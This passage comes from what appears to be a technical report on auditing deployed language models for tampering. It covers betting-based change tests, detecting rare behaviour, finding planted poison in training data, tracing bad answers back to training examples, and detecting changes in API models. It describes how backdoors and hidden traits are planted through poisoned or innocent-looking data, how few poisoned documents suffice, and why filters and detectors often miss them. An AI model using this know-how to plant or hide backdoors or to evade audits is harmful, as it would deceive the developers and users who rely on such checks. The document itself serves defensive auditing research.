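Suppose the tolerance is zero and, on one prompt, the reference answer has a toxicity of 0.1 and the present answer 0.4. If the network φ outputs 0.03 and −0.02 for these scores, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.03 − (−0.02) = 1.05. On another prompt the scores might be reversed, giving a factor of 0.95. If the two models behave alike, each order is equally likely and the average factor is exactly 1, so the gambler has no advantage. This holds only because the auditor fixes φ before seeing the new batch. If the auditor trained φ on the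 same scores it was betting on, φ could fit random variation in them, and the wealth could grow even when the models behave alike.

Suppose the models do differ, and the wealth grows by 5% with each batch. After 61 batches it is 1.05^61, or about 19.6, and the test continues. After 62 batches it is about 20.6, and the auditor reports a change. With 100 prompts in a batch, that takes 6,200 prompts. A larger change makes the wealth grow faster, so the test stops sooner.

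To allow for a tolerance ε, the test divides the gambler's wealth by e^ε after each bet. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is no more than ε, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never greater than e^ε, the division brings the average factor down to 1 or less, and the gambler again has no advantage. The null hypothesis is now that the models differ by no more than ε. Even a small tolerance has a large effect over a batch. With ε at 0.0038 and 100 prompts in a batch, the auditor divides the wealth by about 1.46 after each batch, and the 5% growth above becomes a loss of 28%.

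If an auditor watches one endpoint for years, a gambler who keeps betting on a change that has not happened slowly loses money, and may have almost nothing left when the change comes. *E-detectors* (2022) describes a family of methods that avoid this by, in effect, adding a new gambler with a fortune of 1 at every time step and tracking either the largest fortune or the total. With an alarm threshold of 1/α, the average run length, which is the mean number of steps before a false alarm, is at least 1/α. A retailer that tests hourly and sets the threshold at 8,760, the number of hours in a year, can therefore expect no more than about one false alarm a year.

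Zhou and colleagues extended this approach to a single stream of text or images, where the auditor has only a stored set of earlier examples and no reference model to query. After every observation, the auditor can revise its guess about what has changed. Their false alarm guarantee is exact only as the stored set becomes very large, but in their experiments as few as 30 examples were enough to control false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users' prompts drift as well as models. If the retailer's customers start asking about garden furniture in spring, a monitor on live conversations may raise an alarm about an unchanged model. Auditors can avoid this problem by using a fixed set of test questions.

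### How the betting test performed

Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance. They took three models of 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and fine-tuned each on unsafe answers to weaken its safety training, saving ten corrupted checkpoints during fine-tuning. They gave each checkpoint and its original the same prompts, chosen to provoke offensive text, and scored the replies with an automatic toxicity rater. They ran the test 48 times per checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts each time. The test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect the more corrupted ones.

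To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, for up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. They also compared the betting test with the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeated after every batch of 25 prompts. In 24 runs per model, the standard test raised two false alarms (8.3%) for each of two models, while the betting test raised at most one (4.2%) for any model. This difference is weak evidence, because a test with a true rate of 5% would produce two or more false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time. Li's 75% is much better evidence that repeated testing raises the false alarm rate, and the theorem is better evidence that betting avoids this.

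Richter and colleagues next tested for side effects by fine-tuning Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing computer code. All five versions became more toxic on average. One, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

To choose a tolerance, the researchers changed only the original model's sampling settings, such as the amount of randomness, and measured a distance of 0.0038 between its behaviour before and after. With this distance as the tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions in every run. As they raised the tolerance towards 0.076, the distance to the less restrained model, detection fell, which is expected once the tolerance exceeds the real difference.

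For translation, the researchers chose the tolerance differently, to suit a developer who wants an alarm only if translation quality changes by more than rewording the prompt would change it. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3's average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 0.168 to 0.177, which corresponded to a tolerance of 0.0072. The researchers then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test reported a difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

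With larger models, the same rule gave a tolerance more than eight times as wide. Worked examples raised the score of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, which set the tolerance at 0.0604. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, about 55% better than Llama 3 without examples, yet the test found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The test worked as designed, but an auditor who set the tolerance this way could miss a 50% change in a model's measured quality. The tolerance also depends on how much data the auditor uses to estimate it. In one toxicity comparison, the estimated distance to the corrupted checkpoints kept rising until the researchers had used the entire dataset.

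The test also depends on the scorer. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected as many changes. A scorer that changes over time is a bigger problem, particularly if the auditor scored the reference answers months ago and kept only the scores. Many companies use a language model as the scorer, and its provider can update it without notice.

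Li proposes a way to check whether the scoring model has changed. The auditor keeps a fixed set of answers that people have scored and regularly has the scoring model score them too. The monitored product cannot affect these answers, so if the gap between the model's scores and the human scores changes, the scoring model has changed. This method correctly identified the scoring model as the cause in all 60 runs with a silent switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another, and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt, which also disturbed the main monitor.

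### Behaviour too rare to sample

All these tests need the changed behaviour to appear in the sample. The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks of a dataset. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, n prompts miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, an auditor needs to sample about 30,000 prompts. The auditor also has to recognise the bad answers. A sample of that size can be expected to contain about three, and a scorer that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would also flag about 30 harmless ones, making the bad ones hard to pick out.

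A tolerance makes rare behaviour even harder to detect. The two outputs of φ always differ by less than 1, so a change that affects one answer in 10,000 moves the distance between the models by less than 0.0001. The strictest non-zero tolerance in the toxicity experiment was 0.0038, nearly 40 times larger. At that tolerance, the test would count a model as unchanged if the only difference was that it now did something terrible once in 10,000 answers.

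A backdoor is even harder to detect, because ordinary questions may never contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger for the retailer's refund backdoor is one eight-digit order number. An auditor who put a random order number in each prompt would need about 300 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for such isolated changes. Auditors can improve the odds by searching for likely triggers instead of sampling at random, and researchers have tried this on models with planted backdoors.

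*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no practical test will find. Cruder backdoors may still be detectable. Comparing file hashes will also still reveal that an attacker has replaced a clean model with a backdoored one, however well the backdoor is hidden. If the retailer keeps logs, they will contain the prompt and the improper refund once the attacker uses the trigger.

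How the attacker plants the backdoor also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only supply poisoned training examples, and whose rule for recognising a trigger enters training only through the examples' labels. The attack works only if the model learns the rule from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

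This result helps mainly after an attack is discovered, because the defender needs examples of prompts that trigger the backdoor. It concerns working out the rule for a backdoor, and Kaneko notes that detecting whether a model has one is a separate problem.

### How often an alarm means tampering

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose one model release in 1,000 has been tampered with, and the auditor's test has 99% power and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 releases, 100 have been tampered with and the test catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 releases. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

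These figures assume that the untampered releases have not changed. In practice, many will have new hardware, updated software or an approved new prompt. If a tenth of them contain a harmless change that the test detects as well as it detects tampering, the auditor gets nearly 10,900 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them involve tampering.

Repeating the test on fresh answers removes most of the alarms that came from chance. In the first example, a second independent test would confirm 98 of the 99 real cases and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. In the second example, it would remove almost none of the alarms caused by harmless changes, because those changes are real and would be detected again. To clear those alarms, the auditor has to check each one against the record of approved changes.

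## Experiments on finding planted poison in training data

A test of a model's behaviour will miss a backdoor if none of its prompts contains the trigger. But an auditor can still search the training data for the examples that created the backdoor. Researchers test detectors by planting poisoned examples in a dataset and counting how many the detector finds. Many of these experiments used far more poison than an attacker seems to need.

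### Comparing one month's data with the next

When the retailer's June conversations arrive, the manifest shows which records are new, altered or missing since May, but not whether any of them is harmful. The retailer therefore also compares the content of the two snapshots. It counts the records from each customer account, supplier or web domain and looks for sources that are new or have suddenly grown. It searches for near-duplicates, because someone who wants a model to learn a phrase may repeat it with small variations. If the records have labels, such as a customer's "thumbs up", it compares the share of each label overall and within each source. It also compares how much of the text is in each language.

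The last comparison uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts on similar subjects have similar numbers. The retailer groups May's conversations into clusters by their embeddings, assigns each June conversation to the nearest cluster, and looks for clusters that have grown and conversations that are far from every cluster. Suppose the warranty cluster has grown from 1% to 4% of conversations, and most of the growth comes from six accounts opened in June. A sales promotion could explain the growth, but not why so few accounts produced most of it.

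The retailer should screen the new and altered records first. Suppose it adds 8,000 conversations to 100,000 old ones, and 80 of the new ones are poisoned. The poison then makes up 0.07% of the whole dataset but 1% of the additions. This order assumes the older records are clean, so the retailer should rescan them whenever it gets a better detector.

Published advice is less specific. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* recommends recording where data came from, limiting who can change it, and periodically checking models against trusted datasets. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on one dataset at a time, so the case for screening newly added data first relies more on arithmetic than on experiments.

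### Outliers inside a trained model

Two detectors from 2018 use the representations that a trained model computes for its own training examples. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of a neural network produces from an example. If an attacker has added a mark to pictures of planes and labelled them "bird", the network must learn to answer "bird" for two different reasons, so the representations of real birds and marked planes should differ.

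Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following method:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For all the examples with a given label, record the representation r in one of the later layers, and calculate the average, r̄.
3. Find the direction v along which these representations vary most.
4. Give each example an outlier score of ((r − r̄) · v)², which is large if the example lies far from the average in that direction.
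5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking out 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then train a new network on what remains.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Each run added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark, equal to 5% or 10% of the target label's original images. In nine of the sixteen runs in the main results, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the backdoor still stopped working. The mark had fooled the first network on 74.2% of test images and fooled the retrained one on 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The method missed the most poisoned images in the runs where the backdoor had worked least well before the cleaning.

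Step 5 makes false alarms unavoidable. A defender who expects 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each label, or 3,750 in all, so at least 3,500 clean images are removed too, about 7% of the collection. Removing them did little harm to the network, whose accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%. The false alarms would matter more to an auditor who had to accuse somebody of planting each image.

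Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The defender trains a network, records the last hidden layer's output for every training example, and groups the examples by label. The defender then reduces each output to ten numbers with a standard statistical technique and uses the k-means algorithm to divide each label's examples into two clusters.

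When 10% of a collection of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clusters matched the division between poisoned and clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images gave 58.6%, so the method depends on what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues also reported perfect separation on traffic signs with 15% and 33% poison, and on film reviews with 10%. They had poisoned the film reviews by adding a made-up signature to positive ones and labelling them negative. The most typical words in the smaller cluster included the signature, "good" and "fun", which would make a human reviewer suspicious of supposedly negative reviews.

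K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether either one is poison. A quick way is to calculate the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, clean labels scored up to 0.11 while two of the poisoned ones scored only 0.09 and 0.10, so no threshold separated them all. A slower way, which worked in every test, is to train another network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If it classifies most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, the cluster is probably poison.

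Later experiments were less encouraging. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with no visible trigger. The researchers poisoned 100 of about 800 images in a category and gave the detector the category to search. It flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of categories it found none of the poisoned ones, and at best it found almost half. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores for clean and backdoored sets of images overlapped, with many clean sets scoring higher than backdoored ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), subtle triggers such as a single changed pixel can leave poisoned and clean images too close together to separate.

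Both detectors also first sort examples by label, but most text used to train language models has no labels. Researchers can still apply them to narrower tasks. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models of computer code. Every attack tested in the paper succeeded against these models, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Filters that read the text

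Other detectors examine the text directly, before anyone trains a model on it. One of the simplest measures perplexity, which is how badly an existing language model predicts a passage. For a passage of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the tokens' log probabilities) / n)

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. A filter calculates the perplexity of each document and flags those above a threshold. It should catch gibberish, which has a very high perplexity. It would also flag harmless oddities, such as a customer's message made up mostly of part numbers, but would miss a fluent, false claim about warranties.

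A defender can use a classifier to look for subtler signs. Some learn from examples of both good and bad text, while others learn only from normal text and flag whatever differs from it. The defender can also ask a language model to judge each example.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of abnormal text and a language-model judge on fine-tuning data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. The researchers set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples. Most configurations found no poison, although flagging 2% at random would catch 2% of it on average. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject and contained nothing harmful or garbled.

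Developers of large models already filter web text for quality, which may remove some poison by accident. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for measuring whether content injected into web pages survives crawling, text extraction and filtering. A developer could run a similar test with harmless marked text to learn how much its own filters let through.

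### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

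To measure the attack's effect, researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, while the attack failed with 100. It worked on the largest models even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

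The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in two further sets of experiments. In one, the researchers continued pre-training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

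Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also studied only simple behaviours, and their largest model, with 13 billion weights, was small by commercial standards. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) later reported backdoors that survived a full sequence of clean post-training, including reinforcement learning, again with only a tiny fraction of the pre-training data poisoned. Developers therefore can't count on later training to remove the effects of poison that a filter missed.

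Given these results, the 2018 detection rates seem less relevant to pre-training, because those tests poisoned between 5% and 33% of the examples with a given label. Heavy poisoning can also be noticeable without the trigger. When Seddik and colleagues poisoned half of one batch, the smallest Llama model refused 59% of requests that did not contain the trigger.

The mathematical guarantee for spectral signatures is also easier to meet when the share of poison is large. Tran and colleagues proved that their method can separate poisoned examples from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of poison and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. If one example in a million is poisoned, they must be about 2,450σ apart. The method may still work at shorter distances,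 but the proof does not cover them.

### Sampling and screening a large dataset

If a dataset of 250 million documents (an assumed size) contains 250 poisoned ones, one document in a million is poisoned. By the 3/p rule, an auditor would have to read about 3 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At one document a minute, eight hours a day, that would take 6,250 working days, or about 25 years.

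An accurate enough automatic screen can greatly reduce the reading an auditor has to do. Suppose a screen catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It flags 225 of the poisoned documents and about 250,000 clean ones. Reading every flagged document would still take two years, but an auditor who only wants to know whether there is any poison can read a random sample of them. Reading about 3,300 would take a week and give a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

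The task becomes easy if the auditor also knows that the poison arrived in the latest update. The table compares the whole dataset with an update of 5 million documents that contains all 250 poisoned ones.

| | Whole dataset | Latest update |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Random documents to read for a 95% chance of seeing poison | 3,000,000 | 60,000 |
| Poisoned documents flagged by the screen | 225 | 225 |
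| Clean documents flagged by the screen | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged documents to read for the same 95% chance | 3,300 | 70 |

A developer that only wants a safe model can delete everything the screen flags without reading it. This removes 0.1% of its clean data and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 with which the attack failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. An attacker could respond by planting 2,500 documents, so that 250 get through. Deleting the flagged documents also leaves the developer with no evidence of who planted the poison, unless it keeps copies.

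All of this depends on the assumed figures of 90% and 0.1%. The corresponding figures for the filters in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* were mostly 0% and 2%, and reading every flagged example would not have helped.

### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

Content audits assume that poisoned text contains something to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which the text seems to contain nothing to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat much of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. In some cases, the student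 then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

A reviewer who read all 10,000 lists would find only numbers. One proposed explanation is that a model's preferences are linked to how it chooses apparently unrelated tokens, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's slightly unusual numbers also picks up the preference. In work that Nief and colleagues cite, the effect depended on the few tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differed, and hiding those tokens during fine-tuning eliminated the effect.

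The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) but not when they fine-tuned all of a student's weights, and it was weak if the adapter was too small or too large. It also usually vanished when the student's system prompt differed from the one used in fine-tuning. In one test, a student with the same prompt gave answers containing "wolf" 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Without a system prompt, the fine-tuned student did so 12.9% of the time. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1.

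These limits are less reassuring for the retailer than they might seem. Adapters are a common way to fine-tune, and a company is likely to use the same system prompt every month. The retailer's training conversations also include the assistant's earlier answers, which come from a closely related model. An auditor who tests the assistant with a different system prompt could miss an inherited trait that customers would see. However, Nief and colleagues mainly studied two small open models and preferences for animals, and they could not examine the commercial fine-tuning service on which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably.

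In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a related attack work on ordinary questions and answers. A teacher model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion wrote short answers to general questions, and filters removed every answer that hinted at the liking. Student models from different families still acquired it, whereas subliminal learning had largely failed to transfer between families. After training on 20,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B named Ronald Reagan in 74% of its answers when asked for its favourite in the relevant category, compared with 96% for Qwen3 14B and only 6% for Gemma 4 12B. The same models trained on clean data never named him.

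Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. One used a language-model judge given exact details of how the attack worked and whom it favoured, and another used a different model to paraphrase every answer. A classifier trained on known poison picked the right dataset out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The judge and a simpler check on word frequencies did stop ordinary poisoning attacks.

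Spectral signatures and activation clustering were also among the eleven methods tested, but the setup put them at a disadvantage. The researchers gave them embeddings from a separate text model instead of representations from the trained student model. By default they also poisoned the entire dataset, so a method that looks for a small unusual group had no clean majority to compare it with.

The attacker has to poison a large share of the dataset, which is an obstacle. The attack was about as strong with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so its success depended on the percentage poisoned, unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. Someone who slips a few hundred documents into a web crawl is unlikely to poison a large enough share, but a supplier who writes much of a fine-tuning dataset could. Against such a supplier, the retailer's count of records by source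 is more useful than any filter that checks their content.

### From a bad answer back to its cause

Once a model has given a bad answer, an investigator can work backwards to the training examples responsible. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if the developer added or removed a particular example, without retraining the model. For an output measure f, such as the log probability of the bad answer, the influence of giving slightly more weight to example x is approximately:

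influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

The last term, ∇L(x), is the gradient of the model's error on x, which determines the direction in which training on x moves the weights. H is a matrix that describes how sharply error on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move in each direction, and ∇f describes how the answer changes as the weights move. An example has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the bad answer more likely. The investigator calculates the influence of every candidate example and reads those with the highest values.

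H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses an approximation to trace and suppress toxic training examples in models with billions of weights, and *TuCo* (2025) mentions earlier work on models with up to 52 billion. *TuCo* also notes that the theory does not directly cover models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, as most commercial assistants are. Its own, coarser method measures how much fine-tuning as a whole contributed to a particular answer. The retailer could at least use that measurement to decide whether to look for the warranty advice in its own conversations or in the model it bought.

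Real datasets do not come with a list of the examples that caused each behaviour, so researchers have to plant examples to test whether they can trace a behaviour back to its source. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixes small sets of problem examples into much larger clean sets, fine-tunes models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and checks how many of the top-ranked examples were planted. It covers harmful answers, backdoors and false facts.

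Poison forensics (Shan and colleagues, 2022) groups the training data into clusters, rules out those that do not account for the bad output, and repeats the process on what remains. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) uses it as a baseline in a study of code assistants, where investigators start from users' reports of malicious suggestions and look for the training files behind them. Another method in that comparison gives a language model the report and one training file at a time and asks whether the file could be responsible. This is practical for a few thousand new files but hardly for 250 million documents, so a record of what each update added is useful here too.

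Tracing cannot replace screening, because it begins with a bad output. Tran and colleagues noted, in discussing influence functions, that a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on ordinary test inputs, so there is nothing to trace until somebody uses the trigger.

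## How small a change behavioural tests can detect

If poisoned examples get past the data filters, the retailer may still notice their effect on the trained model's behaviour. A behavioural regression test is a set of prompts that an auditor runs on each version of a model to see whether its answers have changed. The size of change it can detect depends heavily on what the auditor measures. In one set of experiments, a test that compared written answers became reliable only when half of a model's weights had been deleted, while a test that compared probabilities was reliable when fewer than one in a thousand had been deleted.

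### Building a regression suite

Programmers have long kept sets of inputs with known correct outputs and rerun them after every edit to a program. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the practice to language software in a method called CheckList, which has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test checks one simple ability, such as whether the retailer's assistant states the delivery charge correctly. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the customer's name, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test changes something that should shift the answer in a known direction, and checks that it does. For example, if the customer adds that the sofa arrived broken, the assistant should become more willing to offer a refund.

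Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued that developers have to rethink regression testing for models they use over the internet. Providers update these models silently, many questions have no single correct answer, small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result, and the same request can produce different answers.

The retailer could ask the same 200 questions every month so that the results are comparable. A fixed set covers only the topics that somebody thought to include in May, so the retailer also needs questions that change each month. These need reference answers from the trusted version, which nobody can collect after the host has replaced it. The retailer could therefore put 2,000 extra questions to that version in May and use a different 200 of them each month. It should hold back another group of questions for checking alarms. If staff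 have adjusted the system prompt until the assistant passes the fixed questions, the retailer can use the held-back group to check whether the assistant improved generally or only on the fixed questions.

The retailer asks each question ten times and keeps the full answers so it can rescore both months if it changes its scoring method. A text search can count mentions of warranties, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer is helpful.

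To set an alarm threshold, the retailer runs the suite several times on the same version and records how much the results vary. Suppose the assistant normally mentions warranties in 4% of answers. With 2,000 answers a month and no real change, the rates in two months will differ by less than about 1.2 percentage points 95% of the time. A threshold of 1.2 points therefore gives a 5% false alarm rate, but it would catch a real rise to 5.2% only about half the time. To halve the threshold without more false alarms, the retailer would need 8,000 answers a month.

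### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The server turns the logits into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice favours the highest scores. At temperature T, the probability of token i, whose logit is zᵢ, is:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

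If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability, the server picks the first token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% of the time at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest logit.

A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

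Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The retailer's prompt may therefore get slightly different logits at noon and at three in the morning. Chauvin and colleagues credit this explanation to Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who in 2025 proposed batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that produce the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. These kernels do not remove differences between types of chip, and a provider may send successive requests to different types.

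### Comparing scores, text and probabilities

The most familiar way to look for a change is to compare benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly. Overall accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, so Chauvin and colleagues compare each question separately. For P questions, with accuracies aₚ before and bₚ after:

S = (sum of |aₚ − bₚ| over all questions) / P

If accuracy falls from 100% to 50% on one question and rises from 50% to 100% on another, overall accuracy stays at 75% but S is 0.5. The researchers used 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra from MMLU, a test of knowledge, because they need only very short answers.

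Model equality testing, described earlier, compares two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token, so it does not need an answer key. Gao and colleagues also tried counting only identical answers, but this needed far more data because long sampled answers are rarely identical. Counting matching tokens worked with the fewest answers, although it had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Swaps to a completely different model were easier to detect. The test detected every swap in every simulation except those within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for close relatives such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

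Both methods use only the tokens that the server sampled, which reveal little about the underlying probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of a token from 50% to 49%. An auditor who sees only the tokens would need about 39,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting this. An auditor who sees log probabilities would see the token's log probability fall by 0.02. If rounding usually changes the log probability by about 0.01, ten replies from each version are enough.

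Log probability tracking takes advantage of this. The auditor repeatedly sends a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that offer this usually return between 5 and 20 of them. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. The auditor then averages each token's log probability over the replies and compares the averages from the two versions, aᵢ and bᵢ, for all n tokens seen:

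S = (sum of |aᵢ − bᵢ| over all tokens) / n

For example, if the average for "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and the average for "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.14, S is (0.03 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.045. A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference that large.

A one-letter prompt can reveal a change in how a model discusses an unrelated topic, such as sofas, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model. These changes slightly affect its response to every prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried sixteen prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest performed only about 1% better than the shortest.

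### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), looks for border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first output tokens are almost exactly tied.

A tie magnifies small changes if the temperature is low. Let d be the difference between the logits of the top two tokens. If no other token is in contention, the probability of the first is:

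p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose d = 0, so each token has a probability of 50%, and a small change to the weights raises d to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises to 51.2%, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and an auditor would notice within a few replies that the second token had almost disappeared.

A low temperature does not help without a tie. If d is 1, a temperature of 0.01 produces the first token practically every time, both before and after the change. The researchers measure how easy a change is to detect by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the change in the probabilities with the random variation in replies. With two tokens, the square of this ratio is proportional to p(1 − p) / T², which has the following values:

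| Temperature | Tied tokens (d = 0) | Untied tokens (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | practically 0 |

Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for models with any number of tokens. If two or more tokens tie for the top score, the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, for almost every direction in which the weights could change. If one token is ahead, the ratio falls to zero.

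Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers store logits with limited precision, so two nearly equal logits can round to the same number. Varying server load can then change which of the two tokens is chosen. B3IT therefore benefits from non-determinism. A fully deterministic server would settle each tie the same way every time at a temperature of zero, and the auditor would have to search for ties at a slightly higher temperature.

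To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short random prompts at the lowest temperature, three times each, and keeps those whose replies start with different tokens. If a prompt's two possible first tokens are equally likely, all three replies start with the same token with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the search misses a quarter of such prompts. Trying a new prompt still takes fewer requests per border input found than sending a fourth request, unless more than three quarters of all prompts are border inputs. The auditor then collects 50 reference replies to each chosen prompt.

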